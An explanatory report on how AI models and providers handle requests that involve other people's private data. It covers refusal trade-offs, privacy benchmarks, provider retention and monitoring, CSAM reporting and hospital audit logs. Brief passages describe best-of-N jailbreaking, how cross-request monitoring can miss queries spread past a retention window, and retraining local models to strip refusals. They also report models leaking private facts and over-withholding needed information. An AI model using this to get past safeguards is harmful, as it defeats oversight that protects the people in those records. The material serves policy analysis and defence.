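| What the notes reveal | Harm per misuse (H) | Full help | Summary only | Refusal | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerves about a driving test | 5 | 880 | 676 | 0 | Full help |
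| An affair her family does not know about | 50 | −20 | 586 | 0 | Summary only |
| Plans to leave a violent husband | 500 | −9,020 | −314 | 0 | Refusal |

The best answer changes from full help to the summary when H passes about 16, and to refusal when H passes 343. The senders and their words are the same in every row. The model cannot check who is asking, but it can judge from the notes how much damage a misuser could do with them.

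H should include only the harm that the answer adds, because all 20 misusers already have the notes. If the notes are three pages long, a list of fears adds almost nothing, but a list drawn from three years of weekly sessions could save them days of reading. A model can therefore reasonably answer more freely when the material is short.

The obvious weakness of this calculation is that the figure of 20 misusers is a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. Nobody can state the rate of misuse, for the same reasons that convictions are a poor guide to it. In the case of the notes about the affair, if there were five misusers instead of 20, full help would score 745 and the summary about 672. With 100 misusers, full help would score −4,100 and the summary 130. Because the summary does tolerably well either way, there is good reason to prefer it when the mix of honest and dishonest users is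 unknown. The policy can also change that mix. If the words "I am her therapist" reliably produced more help, more dishonest people would type them, and the claim would become weaker evidence.

Some people will object to adding up harms and benefits across different people, because the client whose secret gets out has not agreed to suffer so that 980 therapists can save half an hour. A defender could answer that refusing also harms people, since other clients get a less prepared therapist. That answer is persuasive for mild harms but much less so for grave ones, where most people would want some protections that no amount of saved time can outweigh.

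Another drawback of the bottom row is that the model refuses to help therapists whose clients are in the most danger and whose work is probably the most urgent. When it refuses, the model should at least tell the user that a clinic's own approved tool may be able to help.

### Partial answers

A model has several ways to answer between full help and refusal, and they protect against different things.

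An AI model can do the task while leaving identifying details out of its answer. If a doctor pastes in a note and asks for a shorter version, the chatbot can write "the patient" throughout and suggest using the hospital's approved tool next time. This keeps the name out of the new text, although the chatbot company has already received it. Like the filters that strip names from prompts, this approach helps prevent careless disclosure but not deliberate misuse.

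Another option is to decline only the harmful inference. When the HR officer uploads her sickness file, the model can total each person's absences and decline to guess who is pregnant. It should tell her what it has left out, or she may assume it found nothing. The Model Spec supports this in general terms, since OpenAI wants the model to say explicitly when it cannot carry out an instruction and then attempt the rest. The model also has to decline consistently, because if it refuses to guess only when the absences suggest a pregnancy, the officer can infer from the refusal that they do.

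The model can also ask about purpose. OpenAI tells its model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. This guidance is mainly meant to prevent misunderstandings, not abuse, and a liar can lie in reply. Still, a question can limit what the liar gets. Suppose the model asks the self-described therapist whether she wants a referral letter, a plan for the next session or a handout for the client. An honest therapist gets a better document because each of these needs different details. If a former husband posing as a therapist picks the referral letter, he gets a document that is of little use for frightening anyone.

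Questions take up the user's time, so a model should ask one only when the answer could change what it does. For example, it doesn't need to know why someone wants a rota in alphabetical order. If a model demands a reason for every document that contains a name, users will soon reply with stock phrases, as people do when they have to justify an emergency override too often.

### Altered pictures of real people

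For image requests, the model can often judge the output itself. If someone uploads a class photograph and asks for a sexual image of one of the pupils, nothing about the sender could make that acceptable. The number of honest senders in the calculation above would be zero, so there would be no benefit to weigh against the harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all ban such images, with no exception for any profession.

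Sexual images of adults are a little more complicated because consent could make a difference, and the model cannot tell from a photograph whether the person consented. Anthropic and Google largely avoid the problem by banning sexually explicit content. OpenAI bans intimate content made without consent, so the model has to judge consent from the request. If a user uploads a staff portrait and asks the model to undress the person in it, that should be enough to justify refusal, whether the user is a stranger or that person's line manager.

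How a model should respond to requests for non-sexual mockery depends more on context. OpenAI's rule on using someone's likeness without consent applies where the result could "confuse authenticity". A realistic fake of a pupil cheating in an exam would fall under it, but an obvious cartoon of him as a pig probably would not. The cartoon might still break OpenAI's ban on harassment, Anthropic's ban on humiliating people or Google's ban on bullying and insults. But the pupil may have asked for that cartoon on his leaving card. If the teacher's instructions mention making the class laugh at him, the model should refuse. Otherwise, it could ask what the picture is for or draw something kinder.

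Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on how the company enforces its rules, lists using someone's image without consent among the signs of misuse. On its own, this sign would be unreliable, because a school photographer who edits a portrait to open a child's closed eyes may have the parents' written consent, which the model cannot see. Clinical photographs of children are even harder to judge, and should be handled in a hospital's own tool so that the model need not rely on a user's unverified claim.

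### How well models judge what to pass on

Researchers have tested whether models can tell which facts are appropriate to share in a given setting, mostly using contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's account of when information flows properly. In ConfAIde, an early test, GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39% of the time. PrivacyLens then extended short privacy scenarios into tasks for AI agents. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) considered these tests too simple because a typical item had one secret to protect and one fact to share.

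The test used ten invented people with an average of 147 facts each, on matters such as health, money and legal trouble. The model received all of a person's facts as stored memories and then wrote messages on that person's behalf, for example to a loan officer or a landlord. A fact could be necessary in one message and inappropriate in another. GPT-5 labelled the facts from the viewpoints of people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy, and the researchers counted only the labels on which all three agreed. This limits the test to fairly clear cases. GPT-5 also took the test, and may have had an advantage because it had labelled the facts.

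The main measure is the share of facts that a model improperly revealed at least once across all the tasks, with five answers per task. This is a demanding standard because repetition raises the chance of disclosure. If a model reveals a fact in a proportion p of its answers, the chance that it does so at least once in n answers is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so a 5% chance per answer becomes about 23% over five. With one answer per task, GPT-5 improperly revealed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. With five answers per task, it revealed 25.1% after 40 tasks. Everyday use of an assistant also creates repeated chances of disclosure, much as the test does.

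Qwen-3 32B, an open model, did worst, at 69%. Like other models, it usually chose the right topic but included too much detail. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed, along with 14.3% of those it should not have had. Telling the models to be careful about privacy did not solve this, because they tended to share everything or nothing.

Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in office settings in *CI-Work*, using 125 invented scenarios. In one, a data scientist asks an agent to email her head of department for a larger computing budget. The agent finds relevant usage statistics, but also details of time spent on video games while the system was down, which it should leave out. Each scenario had four items to include and four to leave out. Across nine models, the share of scenarios with at least one leak ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1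 to 50.9% for Grok-3.

Three OpenAI models took both tests.

| Model | CIMemories: facts wrongly revealed at least once | CIMemories: needed facts included | CI-Work: scenarios with a leak | CI-Work: needed items included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% | 21% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% | 28% | 93% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% | 32% | 93% |

GPT-4o leaked the least of the three models in both tests, but it also left out the most information that the recipient needed. Fu and colleagues also found a moderate correlation, about 0.4, across their models between including needed information and leaking unneeded information. Larger models and longer reasoning did not reliably help. Agents also leaked more in messages to superiors than in messages from managers to staff, so an assistant that drafts reports for management may tell managers too much about their staff, including the HR officer's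 colleagues.

All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, and training can change the results considerably. *It Takes Two* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to judge what each context calls for. Over 48 CIMemories tasks, the trained model wrongly revealed under 5% of the facts, compared with about 26% before training. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned to be more helpful may volunteer private details where they are irrelevant, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

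*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) uses a different test from CIMemories, partly because much of the published CIMemories data lacks labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Some of the stored facts in CIMemories also make sense only when read together.

The larger problem for the therapist's request is that both tests assume an honest user. In CI-Work, the data scientist really is one and wants her budget for the reason she gives, and the leaks are mistakes the model makes while doing legitimate work. Neither test includes a person who lies about a job or abuses a real one, so a model could score perfectly on both and still write the list of fears for a former husband. The tests also don't measure how often models refuse professionals outright. They do measure a milder form of excessive caution. GPT-4o left out more than half of what was needed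 on CIMemories, which suggests how much useful information honest users can lose when a model is too cautious.

### What a verified account can establish

An AI company could check professionals' claims in advance and give those it confirms more freedom. Anthropic already does something similar in cybersecurity and the life sciences, where its policy names programmes through which people can apply for adjusted safeguards. Neither programme is designed for a therapist or an HR officer who handles other people's records. OpenAI can make exceptions for particular partners, and may limit each exception to the approved partner, use and conditions. It requires such approval for law enforcement, so a police force cannot just declare that its officers have a good reason.

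Suppose a user says she is a therapist and asks an AI model to list a client's fears from her notes. Confirming her identity, her profession and her relationship to the client would take separate checks. ThePrint, an Indian news outlet, reports that Anthropic's identity check collects details such as an ID number and date of birth, a photo or video of the person, and a facial template made from it. This can show that the account belongs to her. The company would have to consult a professional register to learn that she is a therapist, and only her clinic could confirm that the person in the notes is her client. None of these checks would establish why she wants the list.

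Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that verification excludes the 16 impostors and leaves the 980 honest therapists and the four with a grudge. Full help now scores 980 − 4H and the summary 686 − 0.4H. For the notes about the affair, where the summary was best before, full help is now better, at 780 against 666. For the notes about the violent husband, full help would still do more harm than good, at −1,020, but the summary scores 486, so the model no longer has to refuse. Verification would therefore make it reasonable to give many honest people more help, including those with the most urgent work, though the four remaining misusers would get more help as well.

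Honest people who do not enrol could get less help. Some therapists will not want to hand over a facial template, and others may work in countries whose registers the company cannot search. If 300 of the 980 and all 16 impostors stayed outside the scheme, the share of impostors among unverified senders would rise from 1.6% to about 5%, and a cautious model would have grounds to help those 300 less than before.

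Approving a particular use comes closer to checking a user's purpose than approving a particular person does. A clinic might obtain permission only for session summaries and referral letters, and its assistant could then decline to list a client's fears for anyone, however well qualified. This would keep the list from the therapist with a grudge, but also from colleagues who wanted it for treatment. He could still ask for an ordinary summary of his own client's notes, and that request would look like any other staff member's.

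## What the AI company can see and when it steps in

The therapist with a grudge gets his summary because the model can infer almost nothing about him from a single request. The provider can learn more by running separate checks on the request and the answer, storing both, comparing them with what the same account sent last week, and having an employee read them. The customer's contract limits how much of this the provider may do, and a hospital may have chosen its contract because it prohibits most of these measures.

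### From a prompt to a police report

Suppose the teacher uploads the class photograph to a commercial image tool and asks for a sexual picture of one pupil. Classifiers for categories such as harassment or child abuse check the request when it arrives and may check the picture before he sees it. If a classifier's score passes a threshold, the provider can block the output. It may also store the request for later checks or pass it to a human reviewer.

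According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can by default read business customers' conversations with its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in particular circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. OpenAI states that an outside platform that helps with its reviews receives only content that has already been flagged, and keeps samples only while the review lasts.

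A provider that confirms the abuse can close the teacher's account. This is simple if he pays for the account himself. If he used an assistant that the school built on the provider's model, the provider may be able to identify only the school's account, unless the school's software sends an identifier for each user. Closing the school's account would cut off every other teacher.

US law also requires a company that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the clearing house that received Google's cloud storage reports in the North Carolina case. The law does not require companies to search for such material. Since 2024, they have had to preserve what they report for a year instead of 90 days, which gives the police more time to request it. OpenAI has said it reports requests for this material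 as well as uploads, so the teacher's instruction could lead to a report even if the model refused.

No such duty applies when a nurse pries into her neighbour's file or a manager guesses which of her staff is pregnant. The provider may close the nurse's personal account, but it probably does not know where she works and has no general duty to find out, and her neighbour is unlikely to hear about it.

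### Known images and new ones

Technology companies have long looked for abuse images by matching them against known ones. The software reduces each picture to a hash, a short code that changes little when someone resizes or compresses the picture, and compares it with the hashes of images that reviewers have confirmed as abuse. PDQ, which Meta published in 2019, produces a hash of 256 ones and zeros. Two pictures commonly count as a match if their hashes differ in no more than 31 places. The hashes of unrelated pictures differ in about 128.

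A class photograph is not on any such list because it is innocuous. The sexual image made from it is not on a list either, because the tool has just created it. Matching might work if the teacher put a pupil's face into an abuse image already in circulation, since most of the picture would stay the same.

A classifier can assess a picture that nobody has seen before, but it has to examine more than the upload. The teacher's instruction reveals more, unless he words it carefully, for example by asking for beach clothes and then for smaller ones. The finished picture would then show what he was doing. With non-sexual mockery, such as the cartoon of a pupil as a pig, the instruction is usually better evidence than the picture. The provider therefore needs to judge the instruction and the output together.

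OpenAI scans images and files for CSAM when customers submit them through its API, which lets other companies build its models into their own software. The scan should catch a user who uploads an existing abuse image. It would not normally flag the class photograph, so the other checks would have to stop the edit.

### What each company keeps

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days. These may contain prompts, answers and classifier results. It can keep them longer if the law requires it, or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party from harm. The pupil in the photograph is a third party, so OpenAI would have grounds to keep evidence about the teacher for longer.

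Approved customers can choose zero data retention (ZDR), which excludes their content from these logs. They then become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies. A hospital with ZDR can hardly do this unless it keeps its own record of its staff's prompts. Even with ZDR, OpenAI keeps an uploaded image for manual review if a classifier detects possible CSAM in it. Some features also still store data. For example, a file saved through OpenAI's separate file service stays there until the customer deletes it or a preset expiry date passes.

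OpenAI has since added three arrangements between full logging and ZDR. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed the first, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. Earlier checks for ZDR customers examined each exchange separately. The new system stores exchanges so that software can search for patterns across related requests. For ZDR customers, the exchanges are stored on infrastructure the customer controls. When the software finds a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert but not the prompts or answers, and the customer investigates using its own records. By late November, OpenAI's API documentation listed this as an option and cited a technical white paper. Customers have to set up their own storage and meet other technical requirements.

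After written notice, OpenAI can make some of its models ineligible for Zero Data Retention for particular customers and impose Private Retention or Safety Retention instead. Under Private Retention, it keeps content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and no person reviews them unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which it reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep and read only the content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation.

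Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required that data be retained for at least 30 days when customers use the models it considers most capable and most dangerous if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of these, including Claude Fable 5.2, which is generally available, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which only approved partners can use. Other Claude models are unaffected. Customers who use a listed model through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform must also accept retention, but the data stays with the cloud company.

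Even under zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers. If they flag a session, it may also keep the prompts and answers for up to two years, whatever arrangement the customer has, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. OpenAI's stated exception for ZDR content covers only images flagged as possible CSAM, not text.

Anthropic has softened its rule since June. On 1 September it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets business customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that enterprise customers can now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. In the meantime, Anthropic has offered eligible customers temporary zero data retention on the Fable models for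 their own internal applications.

| Arrangement | What is stored, and where | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | Prompts and answers at OpenAI, up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, ZDR | No prompts or answers in abuse logs, except images flagged as possible CSAM | OpenAI's reviewers, for those images |
| OpenAI, ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Prompts and answers in the customer's storage | The customer, and automated systems |
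| OpenAI, Private Retention | Encrypted content at OpenAI | Automated systems, and people only if the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Flagged content at OpenAI | OpenAI's reviewers |
| Anthropic, most capable models | Prompts and answers for at least 30 days, at Anthropic or the cloud company | Automated systems, and approved reviewers after a flag |
| Anthropic, ZDR | Classifier results, and flagged content for up to two years | Anthropic |
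| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Prompts and answers in the customer's cloud account | The customer, and automated systems |

These arrangements are for organisations. OpenAI's ZDR does not cover its Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, and Anthropic already retains conversations on its consumer plans. So when a doctor pastes a patient's note into her personal chatbot account, the provider keeps the note and her employer can't see it.

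### The argument over retention

Both companies say that some misuse is visible only across several requests. Axios reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Each question could come from a student, but together they may suggest a cyberattack.

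Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. If each version has a 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. A check on single requests would treat the 199th refusal like the first. The same argument applies to misuse of personal data, because a teacher who keeps rewording a blocked request for a pupil's picture also produces a series of similar refused requests.

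The other examples apply less well here. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes software that looks for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. An outsider who uses a nurse's password may log in from an unusual place at an unusual hour, but a nurse who is curious about her neighbour logs in from the ward during her shift. Neither company has published evidence that its monitoring catches people who misuse records they are allowed to open. It might, but a hospital should not accept retention on the assumption that it will.

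Customers object to this retention mainly because of confidentiality. Doctors and lawyers promise to keep secrets, and prompts stored for 30 days on another company's servers can be stolen or demanded by a court. In 2025, a court hearing The New York Times' copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR) because it did not have their data.

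People who are allowed to search stored data may also misuse it. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that Flock Safety, a surveillance company, cut its retention to seven days in August 2026 after dozens of cases of abuse by police. A log kept to catch misuse also holds sensitive records, so it needs the same protection as the files it came from.

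American health law allows AI companies to store patient data under certain conditions. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* explains that hospitals can use the listed models with patient data, including the 30-day retention, if they sign the agreement and configure the models suitably. OpenAI likewise allows patient data under Private Retention and Safety Retention for customers with its healthcare addendum. The Next Web reports that in Europe, storage by the provider is awkward to approve under the GDPR and the rules for health and financial records. A hospital there would have to show why storing patients' details for 30 days is necessary for its purpose, which is harder when the storage has been shown to help only against cyberattacks.

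Anthropic said in an August risk report that it expected to lose customers because of its rule, which is some evidence that it believes its own argument. OpenAI has a commercial reason to promise the opposite, and it offers ZDR to eligible API customers even for GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as its first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. But the two positions have moved closer together, as both companies now offer to let software search for patterns in data that the customer stores, without routine review by their own staff.

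Customers still have to trust that software. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from early September, points out that a program has to unlock data to scan it, so a company's systems can still see data that it promises its employees cannot. At the time, neither company had published an independent audit or its criteria for unsafe use. The article's complaint about missing technical detail may be out of date, because OpenAI's documentation has since cited the white paper.

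Some of the missing assurance could come from hardware. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, discusses confidential computing, which isolates data while a program works on it, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider check what program a server is running. A hospital could use these to verify that only the approved scanner had read its prompts, but not that the scanner's judgments were any good.

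### One picture and forty questions

Two kinds of misuse show most clearly how the arrangements differ. In the first, the teacher makes one sexual picture from the class photograph. In the second, a clerk at a hospital's appointments desk uses the approved AI tool to keep track of his former partner, who is a patient there. Over 60 days he sends 40 queries, asking the tool to summarise her appointment letter, tell him how long a physiotherapy session lasts and list the bus stops near the clinic. An appointments clerk could have a good reason for any one of these queries.

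| Arrangement | One abusive picture | Forty ordinary-looking queries |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | Instruction and result may be in the log for 30 days | About 20 in the log at any time |
| OpenAI, ZDR | Checked once; only images flagged as possible CSAM remain | Each checked once, with nothing left to compare |
| OpenAI, ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Same CSAM exception | Software may compare those still in the customer's storage |
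| OpenAI, Private Retention | Does not cover the image-editing service | Perhaps only a sample |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Does not cover the image-editing service | None, unless a classifier flags one |
| Anthropic, most capable models | A flagged request may stay for up to two years | About 20 available for comparison |
| Anthropic, ZDR | Classifier result, and perhaps the flagged request | Classifier results, probably all harmless |
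| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | A flag may go to the employer | About 20 in the employer's own cloud, if it keeps 30 days |

Long retention adds little to detection in the teacher's case, because a classifier can work from a single request. Stored data matters later, when a reviewer or the police want to see the evidence. OpenAI's exception for flagged images preserves some of that evidence even under ZDR, but only if a child appears to be involved. If the teacher made a sexual picture of an adult colleague through a ZDR account, OpenAI might block it but would not keep the picture.

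OpenAI's documentation lists its dedicated image-editing service as eligible for ZDR but not for the two newer kinds of retention, Private Retention and Safety Retention. Those two cover the main text services, which also accept images as inputs. This coverage fits a policy written with cyberattacks in mind.

The company has to judge the clerk by the pattern of his queries, so detection could depend on how many days the log covers. Suppose, using invented figures, that one clerk in 10,000 is following somebody, and that each of these queries is 1.3 times as likely to come from such a clerk as from an honest one. After one query, the chance that the clerk is following somebody is only about 1 in 7,700. After 40, the odds have been multiplied by 1.3^40, or about 36,000, and the chance is 78%. But if he spreads the 40 queries evenly over 60 days, a 30-day log holds only about 20 of them. Those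 20 multiply the odds by about 190, which leaves the chance just under 2%.

Safety Retention would do worse than the 30-day log, because it keeps only what a classifier has flagged, and none of these queries looks wrong. Private Retention may keep flagged content and a sample of requests. If the sample contained one query in ten, the software would have about four of these queries to check.

The calculation makes the software look more accurate than it is, however, because it treats each query as independent evidence. An honest clerk arranging a complicated course of treatment may also ask 40 questions about one woman, and once he has asked 20, the next 20 are no surprise. A system that flagged everyone who repeatedly asked about the same patient would mostly flag conscientious staff. Only the hospital is likely to know whose appointments each clerk was handling, or that one of the clerks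 used to live with the patient.

Sending the flag to the employer therefore makes sense for this kind of misuse, even though the companies designed this arrangement for other threats. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, alerts go directly to the customer, whose staff review them. The hospital would still need software that looked for one employee's repeated interest in one person, and neither company says its system does this.

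The clerk may be able to delete some of the evidence himself. During the New York Times lawsuit, OpenAI said that administrators control retention on ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, while each ChatGPT Team user decides whether to keep a conversation. OpenAI removes deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. A small clinic on the Team plan could therefore lose the clerk's queries before anyone asked about them.

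### A photograph taken for the doctor

A provider that steps in can also harm an innocent person. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied them to his Google account. A doctor diagnosed an infection and prescribed antibiotics. Two days after he took the photographs, Google disabled the account.

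Kashmir Hill reported the case in The New York Times in August 2022, identifying the man only as Mark. He lost his email, contacts, years of family photographs and his phone number, which Google also supplied. Google's report led to a police investigation. The detective concluded that no crime had occurred, but had trouble telling Mark because his phone and email no longer worked. Google refused to restore the account even after Mark sent it the police report.

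The photographs were new, so they could not have been on any list of known images. Google's classifier recognised a new picture of a naked child, as it was built to do. Human reviewers did not correct the mistake. A Google executive told Hill that they had not noticed any rash or redness. They judged the picture without the nurse's message, which would have explained it.

A doctor who uses AI to assess pictures of children's skin conditions could trigger the same alert many times. Suppose a group of hospitals sends 100,000 such pictures in a year, one of which is abusive, and the classifier catches it but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. The provider would receive about 101 alerts, only one of them correct, which is a precision of about 1%.

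Organisations now have better ways to deal with some false alarms than Mark had. Under Private Safety Processing, a hospital can look up the flagged exchange in its own system, see that a dermatologist was treating the child, and appeal. A parent with an ordinary consumer account has no hospital to appeal on their behalf. To persuade OpenAI, though, the hospital may have to hand over the patient data that the arrangement was meant to keep private. Tetali lists appeals among the unsolved problems of such designs. Images flagged as possible CSAM remain outside the arrangement because OpenAI still keeps them for manual review and reporting. An OpenAI reviewer can therefore see a clinical photograph of a child even if the hospital has ZDR.

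AI companies are also reporting far more than before. OpenAI sent the American clearing house 75,027 reports about 74,559 pieces of content in the first half of 2025, up from 947 reports in the first half of 2024. It attributed the rise partly to having more users and to new features that accept images. These figures do not show how many offenders there are, because each report is an alert that somebody still has to investigate, and a single user may account for many reports.

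The totals for the whole industry are even harder to interpret. The clearing house received about 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024 and, according to Bloomberg, more than a million in 2025. The great majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found the material in data collected to train its models. Those reports concern pictures already on the internet, not what Amazon's customers did with its AI tools. None of the totals shows how many of the people reported were teachers, doctors or others who had the original photograph for their work.

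### Tools that no provider monitors

Anyone with a suitable computer can download an image or language model and run it without an internet connection. The organisation that released the model does not receive the prompts, so it cannot scan, store or report them, and the user has no account for it to close. It may have trained the model to refuse some requests, but a user with the files can retrain the model or pick a version that someone else has altered.

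Some online services offer little protection because misuse is their business, such as websites that advertise sexual edits of ordinary photographs. A legal duty to report may have little effect when the operator is hidden or abroad.

Running a model privately is also one of the best ways to protect patients. A hospital that does so on its own servers sends nothing to an AI company, which removes the confidentiality problem and the risk that an outside reviewer sees a child's clinical photograph. But the hospital also loses the company's classifiers and has to supply its own. If it doesn't, the system that handles both the clerk's 40 queries and the doctor's discharge letters is unmonitored.

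If a teacher copies the class photograph to a computer at home and edits it there, neither the provider nor the school's filters can detect or stop it. The school may have a record of the download, but it would look routine for a picture of his own class. Discovery may then depend on a cloud storage company or a pupil, as in the school cases described earlier.

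## Auditing staff use inside the organisation

The school would record that download as one line in an access log. An employer can learn more by comparing such a line with records outsiders rarely have, such as class lists, rotas, appointments and the prompts staff type into approved AI tools. Most published research on these comparisons uses hospital logs.

### What each log holds

An entry in a hospital's access log normally shows the employee, the patient, the action and the time. *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a dozen entries from Epic, a widely used records system, with actions as small as selecting the medications tab. The study used four months of entries from one neonatal intensive care unit, too many for anyone to read. They covered 2,840,249 actions on the records of 382 patients, or more than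 7,000 per patient.

Access logs also have gaps. Tewfik, Minzter and colleagues (2025) note in *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* that logs vary in detail between vendors and contain inaccuracies. Even a perfect log would show only that a clerk opened a page, not that he wrote down an address from it.

A prompt log can show part of what happens next. Suppose the nurse who wondered whether her neighbour was an alcoholic works at a hospital that keeps both logs. The entries for one afternoon might look like this.

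| Time | Log | User | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Access | Nurse 217 | Opened discharge summary, patient 5531 |
| 14:05 | Prompt | Nurse 217 | Pasted a summary and asked for a plainer version |
| 14:20 | Access | Nurse 217 | Opened laboratory results, patient 8804 |
| 14:23 | Prompt | Nurse 217 | Typed a liver test result and asked whether the man is an alcoholic |

The access log shows that a nurse opened two records, and a separate prompt log shows a question about an unnamed man. To join the logs, software first matches the nurse's login across the two systems. It then checks each access against ward lists and appointments, and finds that patient 5531 is on her ward but patient 8804 has no connection with her work. Finally, it compares the prompts she sent soon after the unexplained access with patient 8804's record, and finds the same liver result in both. DLP software would probably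 miss this prompt, but joining the logs can catch it because the unexplained access identifies which record to compare it with.

Timing alone would be weak evidence. If a nurse sends 20 prompts at random moments in an eight-hour shift, the chance that at least one falls within ten minutes after the nurse opens a given record is about one in three. A reviewer who relied on timing would often link records to unrelated prompts.

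Matching the access log to the AI log fails if the nurse asks her question on her own phone, and it may fail if she waits until the next day. If a hospital's AI agent opens records through its own account, the access log lists the agent and not the nurse who gave it the task. The hospital needs to set up the system so that each entry also names the person who made the request.

### Getting prompts out of AI products

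By late 2025, the main workplace AI products all gave employers some way to obtain staff prompts, though they divided up the information differently.

| Product | What the employer can obtain |
|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Audit records of who used it, when, and which files it drew on; the text of prompts and answers through a separate search tool |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Conversations and uploaded files, through an interface for archiving and security software |
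| Claude Enterprise | Activity logs, and conversation content through a similar interface |
| Gemini in Google Workspace | Conversations in the Gemini app, which administrators can search and export with Google Vault |

Copilot's list of files is particularly useful for joining Copilot logs with other records, because it shows which files the assistant consulted to answer a question, including any the employee never opened. None of these exports covers personal accounts or assistants that the employer has built on a provider's model. The employer has to keep the prompt logs for assistants it builds, particularly under zero data retention (ZDR).

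### Rules about surnames and addresses

Many hospitals use simple rules to detect staff prying into records. Their software raises an alert when an employee opens the record of someone who shares the employee's surname, a colleague, a neighbour or a public figure. These rules are easy to explain to staff, and they cover common reasons for prying.

They also produce a lot of alerts. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee made about 1.8 million accesses each workday and set off more than 30,000 alerts. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) applied a narrower set of rules to 56 working days of the same hospital's logs from 2017. Those rules still raised about 460 alerts a day, 197 of them only because the employee and patient shared a surname. Most surname alerts are false, since a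 doctor called Smith will treat many patients called Smith.

Rules can also miss serious cases. The appointments clerk who follows his former partner does not share her surname and no longer lives at her address. Unless she works at the hospital or lives nearby, none of the Vanderbilt rules would apply to him.

### Looking for a reason for each access

Another approach is to look for explanations of proper accesses, so that reviewers can concentrate on the rest. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, observed that a hospital's database often contains the reason someone opened a record. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, that explains why Dr Dave looked at her file. They define an explanation as a path through the database from the patient to the employee who opened the record. Alice's appointment with another doctor would not explain Dr Dave's access, because it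 does not connect her to him.

They tested the idea on one week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System, which recorded about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. Four manually written explanations covered 90% of the accesses: the patient had an appointment with the employee, the patient had a visit with the employee, the employee had written a document about the patient, or the employee had opened the same record before.

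The last of these mattered most, because the other three explained only about 11% of the accesses in which an employee opened a given record for the first time. Appointment records usually name the doctor but not the nurses, so the researchers had to infer who worked together. They linked employees who had opened the same patients' records, then grouped them with a clustering algorithm. One group clearly consisted of cancer centre staff. Another combined psychiatric staff with the medical students training there that week, which a list of departments would not have shown. With these groups added, the explanations covered over 94% of accesses on the last day of the log.

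Counting an earlier access as an explanation for a later one is risky. If a nurse pries into her neighbour's file on Monday and opens it again on Tuesday, the audit will count Monday's access as the explanation for Tuesday's. A hospital could avoid this by accepting a repeat access only if the first one had an explanation of its own.

Because no accesses in the Michigan log were marked as misuse, Fabbri and LeFevre mixed in an equal number of fake accesses, pairing employees and patients at random. More than 90% of the accesses that their group-based explanations covered were real. This test is easier than a real audit because a random pair will seldom have any connection. Only about three in 10,000 possible pairs of employee and patient appeared in the log. People who pry often choose someone they know, and if a nurse looked up a patient of the doctor she works with, her access would have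 a group-based explanation.

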